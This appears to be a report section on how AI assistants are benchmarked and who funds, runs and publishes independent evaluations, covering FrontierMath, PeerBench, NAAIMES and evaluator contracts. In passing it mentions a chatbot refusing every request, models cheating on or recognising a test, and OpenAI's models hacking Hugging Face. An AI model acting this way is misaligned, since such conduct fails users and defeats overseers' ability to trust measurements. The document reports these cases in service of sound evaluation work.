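Neither test measures usefulness. A system could do well on MLPerf by answering quickly with a model that helps nobody, and a chatbot that refused every request could get a high grade on AILuminate. MLCommons could keep its hidden prompts, review rounds and advertising rules for a test of usefulness, but it would need people from outside the member companies to judge finished work or take part in field trials. Peer review would also be less effective, because a rival can find a broken rule in a log but can't tell whether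 a letter of condolence suited the person who asked for it.

### Watching scientists at work

National laboratories can test assistants on their own staff. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together laboratories, universities and companies that work on large AI models for science. One of its founding members, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, published a method called EAIRA in 2025 for testing models as research assistants. It has four parts:

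- multiple-choice questions, which test factual knowledge
- open-ended questions, which test reasoning and problem-solving
- laboratory-style experiments, in which researchers work through a real problem with a model and assess its help closely
- field-style experiments, which collect many scientists' exchanges with models across different subjects

The inexpensive tests can rule out weak models before scientists spend time testing them. The field-style experiments come closest to measuring usefulness because the scientists bring their own problems, but these experiments have no comparison group. A laboratory could add one by randomly assigning some tasks to be done without the model, though METR's experience with programmers suggests that many scientists would object.

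### A network of government institutes

Governments have a joint body for the science of testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

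The members began with a joint test of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. NIST describes the test as a proof of concept, meant to explore differences in method rather than produce new findings about the model. The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, when members met in Seoul.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers tests that software or an AI judge can grade. It advises evaluators to write down why the test is needed and what it should measure, then look for existing benchmarks that fit and inspect some of the questions by hand. Before the full run, they should try the test on a few questions to catch faults. They should check any AI judge against human graders on a representative sample. They should also keep complete records, report margins of error and look for signs that a model cheated or recognised the test.

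Much of the guidance covers how to get the best performance from a model without making the score misleading. To keep lucky results out of the final score, NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the total for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

On a small benchmark, this leaves too few questions for the final score. With 500 questions, the final set would have 100 to 150, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, compared with 3.5 points if all 500 counted. According to a footnote, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the number of questions matters more. For most small benchmarks, it would be better to adjust the prompts on a few dozen questions, or on a different test, and keep the rest for the score.

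The guidance is sensible, but it leaves out most of the methods that come closest to measuring usefulness. It doesn't cover agents, expert assessment of professional work, or studies of what people achieve with an assistant, and it doesn't explain how to write a new test or interpret the results. NAAIMES acknowledges that automatic grading can lead evaluators to choose qualities that are easy to score over the ones they care about.

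Members have published separate papers on some of the gaps. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Singapore institute discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. This matters for assistants because people use a product with its own tools and instructions. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The network plans to work on agents next.

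For now, NAAIMES helps evaluators work in similar ways, but it doesn't rank assistants for buyers. To become the standing body that supporters want, it would need a shared bank of hidden questions, staff to run the tests, and an agreement on what to publish when a member's companies do badly.

### PeerBench and sealed exams

*Benchmarking is Broken*, by Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), proposes running AI tests more like university entrance exams. The questions would stay secret until the test, every model would take it under the same supervised conditions, and the organisers would publish old questions and replace them with new ones. The paper also describes a working prototype, PeerBench, which relies largely on a community of contributors and reviewers.

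A contributor writes a set of questions and a program to score the answers, then registers a hash of both. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The contributor can therefore prove later that the questions are the ones the models answered, without revealing them beforehand. The registered models answer the questions, and at least three reviewers see small samples and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

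Better tests count for more in a model's overall score. The weight of each test is:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (reputation / 100)

Quality is the reviewers' average rating, and reputation depends on the contributor's record. The reputation term is capped at 0.6, and a negative weight becomes zero. An established contributor's poor test could count for more than a newcomer's decent one. A contributor with a reputation of 200 would get a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rated 0, while a newcomer with almost no reputation would get 0.56 for a test rated 0.8.

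The reviewers' incentives are a bigger problem. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the other reviews of the same test. If two reviewers give a test a high rating and a third notices that several answers are wrong, the third can protect their reputation by agreeing with the others. Hiding the reviews until everyone has submitted theirs would help. So would giving credit to reviewers whose objections prove correct after the questions become public.

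Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty in deciding when to test each model. In the fairest design, contributors write the questions before the models come out, all the models answer them at the same time, and nobody uses those questions again. But developers would have to wait for the next exam, contributors would have to keep writing new questions, and models from different exams would be hard to compare.

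The prototype instead prioritizes testing new models immediately, although a company may already have seen the questions when it entered an earlier model. Wohnig and colleagues expect scores to become fair once those questions have been retired. If PeerBench had 200 live tests and replaced ten a week, this would take 20 weeks, and the company might have released another model by then. The prototype also sends questions to models through their developers' online services, so it can't yet provide the sealed conditions the paper recommends.

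A benchmark that uses hashes and reputations still needs an institution to run the server, check identities, and investigate and punish cheating. PeerBench's penalties include taking money that participants have deposited. For the full exam system, Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit as the host, funded by entry fees and public money.

### Paying for scarce experts

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue for publicly funded institutes because useful test questions are becoming more expensive to produce. As models improve, fewer people can write questions that distinguish between the best models.

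Esposito and Zhang, like supporters of an open commons, expect private organisations to spend too little on tests that benefit everyone. Suppose a new set of questions costs $100,000 and is worth $300,000 in total to the people who rely on the results, but the company that pays for it would get only a fifth of that, $60,000. The company would lose money by writing the questions, even though society would gain. A public institute could pay for them because it counts everyone's benefit.

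The cost also returns every year. Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark's value as a stock that wears out:

value next year = (1 − *d*) × value this year + new value

Here *d* is the share of the value lost each year as models improve and questions leak. To keep the value at 100 when *d* is 0.3, the institute must add 30 a year. If models improve faster and *d* rises to 0.5, it must add 50 a year, and each new question may also cost more. A one-off grant for building a benchmark would therefore be a poor way to fund this work.

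The evidence that experts are scarce is weaker than the argument. It comes from one hiring platform, micro1, and covers more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, this work paid them 15% to 25% more per hour than their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more. This shows that demanding work pays better, but not that the cost of questions rises faster and faster as AI models improve, which Esposito and Zhang assume in their model.

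A government could also afford a premium of 50%. Experts spent more than 31,000 hours on ASI-Bench, the set of 60 research projects. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $3.1 million, or $4.65 million with the premium. This is expensive for a university group, and about three times what TREC cost in a typical year, but it is not much for a national programme. AI may also reduce the work, as it did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

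Esposito and Zhang want each institute to hide the questions it currently uses but publish how it works, including who governs it, how it chooses experts and when it retires a question. Publishing the procedures would make an institute easier to hold to account without helping anyone train on the test. But it wouldn't reveal wrong reference answers, so outsiders would still need to see some of the questions.

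### Slow tests, powerful members and shared mistakes

The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that a yearly cycle is too slow for AI models. TREC had a similar problem keeping up. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that it had "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told Rowe and colleagues that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, because its collections hadn't kept up in size with those that search companies used.

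A permanent staff can make testing faster, though. Much of TREC's year goes into choosing tasks and preparing data, which a standing body could finish before a new model comes out. Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours, so 25 full-time graders could do it in two weeks. Keeping the tasks up to date is harder because, unlike the companies, a public body doesn't see what millions of people ask their assistants. It would need regular samples of real requests, with users' permission.

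Large members may also shape a test to suit themselves. Esposito and Zhang point out that the more a score affects sales or regulation, the more a company gains from influencing which questions are included. Suppose two assistants compete on 100 tasks and each wins 50. If a committee drops ten of the second assistant's wins as "unrepresentative", the first wins 56% of the remaining tasks, even though nobody has falsified a score. Governments have interests too. CAISI (2026), the US member of NAAIMES, states that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, although it also promises to support high standards of measurement.

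Wohnig and colleagues suggest a board with rotating members from several institutions. This would help, but new members may come from the same few companies. As a more direct safeguard, the staff could calculate how each proposed change would affect every company's score and publish the result with the decision. The committee could still drop the ten tasks, but everyone would see which companies gained.

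A single authority can also spread its mistakes. For example, developers relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit of the remaining faults. If evaluators in ten countries all followed the NAAIMES rule of thumb on small benchmarks, they would all report scores with needlessly wide margins of error. Comparing their results wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have made the same choice.

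The best protection is to have more than one body. TREC has already inspired similar programmes in other countries, which set their own tasks. Two institutes that tested assistants could write their questions separately and each run the other's test once a year. If an assistant came first on one test and eighth on the other, the institutes would have to find out whether the questions, the graders or the set-up had caused the difference. Two institutes would cost more than one, but less than letting every government and company build its own tests.

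Even an established body can't be sure of its budget. In its call for tasks for 2027, TREC (2026) warns that NIST can't yet predict what resources it will have for human judging. A test of assistants would need far more human judging than a test of search does, so its organisers would need multi-year funding before they could promise to keep it going.

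## Who pays the evaluator and who controls what is published

A test that runs for years needs continuing funding, and the companies with the most to spend are often the ones whose assistants it ranks. Supporters of an open commons and supporters of a standing body want many of the same safeguards, but they disagree about funding. A commons can run on volunteers' time, small grants and computing power donated by companies. A standing body needs a regular income from members, customers or taxpayers. Any of these funders may try to influence the test or the report.

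### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute had approached several other possible funders first, and the technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

The November announcement didn't mention OpenAI because the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it. Epoch AI asked before the announcement but didn't get permission until OpenAI was about to launch its o3 model in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI advertised that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a partner but still didn't say that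 OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the complaint public. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to the post they did not know OpenAI was involved, even after the o3 launch. They had promised to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. The contract does not fully explain this, because Epoch AI admits it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

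Epoch AI replied that OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of the 300. For those 50, OpenAI gets only the problems, so that Epoch AI can test models on problems whose solutions no developer has. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute had made mistakes, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. The ownership of the problems did not change, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set.

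Having the solutions doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them. But even a company that keeps a promise not to train on them can try each new version of a model on 250 problems and release the one that scores best. If 50 versions could each solve about a quarter of such problems, the best score would be about 6 points too high by luck alone, as with private testing on Arena. Luck can't explain most of a rise from 2% to 25%, but it could easily put the company ahead of a close rival that has never seen the questions.

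The 50 held-back solutions are a weak check. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems and 15% of these 50, the 10-point gap would be within the margin of error of about 11 points. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. A larger set that no developer had seen would have cost more but made the scores easier to believe.

### How evaluators earn their money

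Grants can make an evaluator less dependent on the companies it tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, show what a partly grant-funded organisation can disclose. Their employer, the nonprofit research organisation RAND, paid for the work from its own income and from philanthropic gifts and grants. They state that donors have no influence over the findings, point readers to a full list of donors, and name the three language models that wrote most of the first draft. They also recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for tests run outside the leading laboratories, with hidden questions under strict access controls.

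A grant may not cover the cost of running the models, though, so an evaluator that refuses a company's fee can still depend on the company for computing. METR, the nonprofit behind the trials with programmers, investigated a hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that came to light in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for them. The $400,000 is ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their 21,730 agent runs.

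Member fees spread the cost over many companies. MLCommons gets part of its income this way, and no single company can end its funding. It publishes its rules, its results and the names of its members, but outsiders still can't easily see which member argued for which task.

Other evaluators sell their services to developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic disclosed the arrangement and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Arena's customers also include companies whose models it ranks. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is fixed.

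A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need to let a developer own its questions, the way Epoch AI did. In July 2026, for example, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes the datasets as blind, meaning that developers don't see them beforehand. But a publicly funded evaluator's budget depends on politicians and can be uncertain from year to year, as TREC's is.

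### Separating the payer from the tester

A company that chooses its own evaluator can try several and publish the most favorable report. Suppose three honest evaluators would each miss a certain fault 30% of the time, independently of one another. If somebody else picks the evaluator, the company has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the company can try all three, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Evaluators may also become less honest if they learn that strict ones lose customers.

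*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks shopped around for credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. As a result, securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

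The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to put a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Companies that opt in would pay a fee, which would support a range of auditing firms, including new ones. The clearinghouse would accredit firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit, so companies would not choose their own auditors. Private firms would do the testing under government oversight, partly because, according to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The proposal's weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out.

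Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their independent verification organisations are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The money would reach them in six steps:

1. A law makes companies that develop or deploy AI tools pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their products need.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. A public body approves its budget, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
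3. An oversight body, which houses the fund but doesn't govern it, accredits evaluators for particular kinds of work and can withdraw the accreditation.
4. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a test plan. The administrator first rules out inadequate plans and then compares costs, while a committee with fixed terms oversees the assignments.
5. The company may object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it may not pick a replacement.
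6. The fund pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as the delivery of the evidence. The fee doesn't depend on whether the company passes or how many faults the evaluator finds.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and getting second opinions, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto either. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they test. Staff who own shares in a company, or whose close family members do, would have to stay out of its evaluation.

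Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of these bodies don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. One of their main precedents is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and collects fees from those companies by law. That makes it a good precedent for collecting the money, but each company still hires its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent for assigning the evaluator, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, although it can also let the firm make the appointment.

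A round of bids and objections could also take longer than the gap between new models, since leading laboratories release one about every two months on average. The fund could avoid the delay by hiring several evaluators for a year at a time and assigning one to each new model.

Some proposals give the industry a larger role. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body in which independent experts review models under federal oversight, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be based on Finra, which regulates American brokerage firms. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Companies would opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. Competition may keep prices down, but if companies can choose their verifier, they can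 pick a lenient one.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) doubts that the division of roles in an industry-run system would last, citing the history of self-regulation in the securities markets. Its *Reforming PCAOB* also objects to guaranteed fees, arguing that the accounting board can tax every public company and so has an almost unlimited budget with little oversight. This is a real drawback of compulsory fees, which protect an evaluator from angry companies but also from people with good reason to think it wastes money. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for public approval of the budget is meant to prevent that.

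A voluntary fund would need an independent manager too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a nonprofit that takes advice from industry and civil society, partly to reduce the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money.

The best precedent for researchers who want to test usefulness may be the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, but its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A research consortium could copy this arrangement without a new law.

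The consortium would also need to limit its dependence on any one funder. Suppose it tests 20 assistants a year on professional work and each test takes 2,000 hours of expert grading, as GDPval does. At $100 an hour, grading would cost $4 million a year. If one company paid for everything, it could end the programme after a bad result. If ten funders paid equal shares, losing one would leave a gap of $400,000 a year, which a modest reserve could cover until the consortium found a replacement.

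### Who decides what the public can read

An evaluator with secure funding may still need a company's permission to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

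More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out stricter terms in September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have:

- full editorial control
- no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
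- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties
- the right to publish findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited process for redactions

The signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports gives METR much of the control over what it publishes. "Confidential information" could be a much broader category than the signatories' list, since a company might treat an embarrassing test result as confidential, though how much this matters depends on the exact contract. Even an assessor that is free to refuse OpenAI's request for a delay may agree because it wants access to the next model.

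Some of the signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms. They also know from experience how companies can obstruct an evaluation, so their list is a good starting point for a contract.

Access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns. An evaluator might work in the company's office and be allowed to read every log, but learn little if the company's staff pick 20 easy tasks for the test. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their question, methods and required evidence before they start, and to explain any later changes. Evaluators should also be able to report that they had too little evidence for a conclusion, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

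Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company has to correct something. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings from many evaluations. This would protect trade secrets but leave outsiders unable to check the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A vague public statement with official approval could easily have that effect.

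### What carries over to tests of usefulness

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover assessments of risk, not usefulness. The recent laws have a similar focus. Starting in 2028, for example, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. California will license independent evaluators by then, but won't require any company to use one. Robbins (2026) points out in *Toward University AI Testing Stations* that calls for outside testing have largely been about safety, not about whether the facts that assistants give are reliable. Robbins wants universities to help fill this gap.

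Testing usefulness requires less help from the developer, because an evaluator can often buy the assistant like any other customer, without signing an agreement that lets the company edit the report. Only an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model or read the company's internal records has to negotiate. A consortium could therefore refuse redactions to reports on products already on sale and accept them only where it relied on private information.

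Delays in publishing are especially harmful for tests of usefulness, because people use the results to choose a product. If a company releases a new model every two months and holds up a report for eight weeks, it might already have replaced the assistant by the time the report appears. The consortium could give the company two weeks to point out factual errors, then publish the report with the company's reply.

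Evaluators can't buy information about how people use an assistant at work or school. Kalkar and colleagues call this downstream information, which includes usage logs, complaints and records of how people check the system's output. Schools, hospitals and businesses hold much of it, but often nobody collects it. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator with expertise in education would test an AI tutor built on a leading model, and the developer, schools, teachers and parents would each receive the findings in the detail that suits them. The result would apply only to that version of the tutor in that setting. This limit is sensible because the trials of AI tutors found very different effects in different schools.

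The rules on payment apply to tests of usefulness with little change. A developer can advertise a high score, so it has at least as much reason to influence the evaluator as in a risk assessment.

### Rules for a research consortium

Universities and nonprofits could adopt most of these rules by contract before they accept any money or test any assistant, though several of the rules are too new to judge. They could also build on existing work to make scores easier to check. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes one example, the cooperation between the UK's AI Security Institute and the EvalEval Coalition. The table covers the main failures a consortium should plan for.

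| Known failure | Rule | Who already uses it | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer owns the questions and has most of the answers, as with FrontierMath | Only the consortium's staff hold the scored questions and answers before a test | NIST, in TREC and its new AI programme | Well for search systems; the AI programme began only in July 2026 |
| A developer enters many versions and fits them to the hidden test | Cap entries per company, count every variant, and use fresh questions for the final ranking | Kaggle keeps separate data for the final ranking | Protects the final ranking but not the scores shown earlier |
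| A company publishes only its best scores, as private testing on Arena allows | Register each test in advance and publish every result | Google registered its analysis plan for the tutor trial in Sierra Leone | Useful for a single trial; no benchmark in Evaluation Cards had linked to such a plan |
| A company cuts or delays an unfavourable report | Give the evaluator the final say, list the permitted redactions and set a deadline | Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports | Too new to judge |
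| Wrong answers or faulty runs distort a ranking | Publish a correction with the reason, and keep the old record | Every Eval Ever | Nobody had disputed a record when its makers described the rule |
| An evaluator depends on money from a company it tests | Pool the money, let someone else assign the evaluator, and exclude staff who own shares | The Health Effects Institute has joint funding and independent reviewers | A precedent from outside AI; the full rule is still only a proposal |
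| Organisers keep a test that no longer separates the best systems | Set the conditions for retirement at the start and keep old results public | Artificial Analysis regularly replaces saturated tests | Kept its index current, but it put off some changes, and scores from different versions aren't directly comparable |
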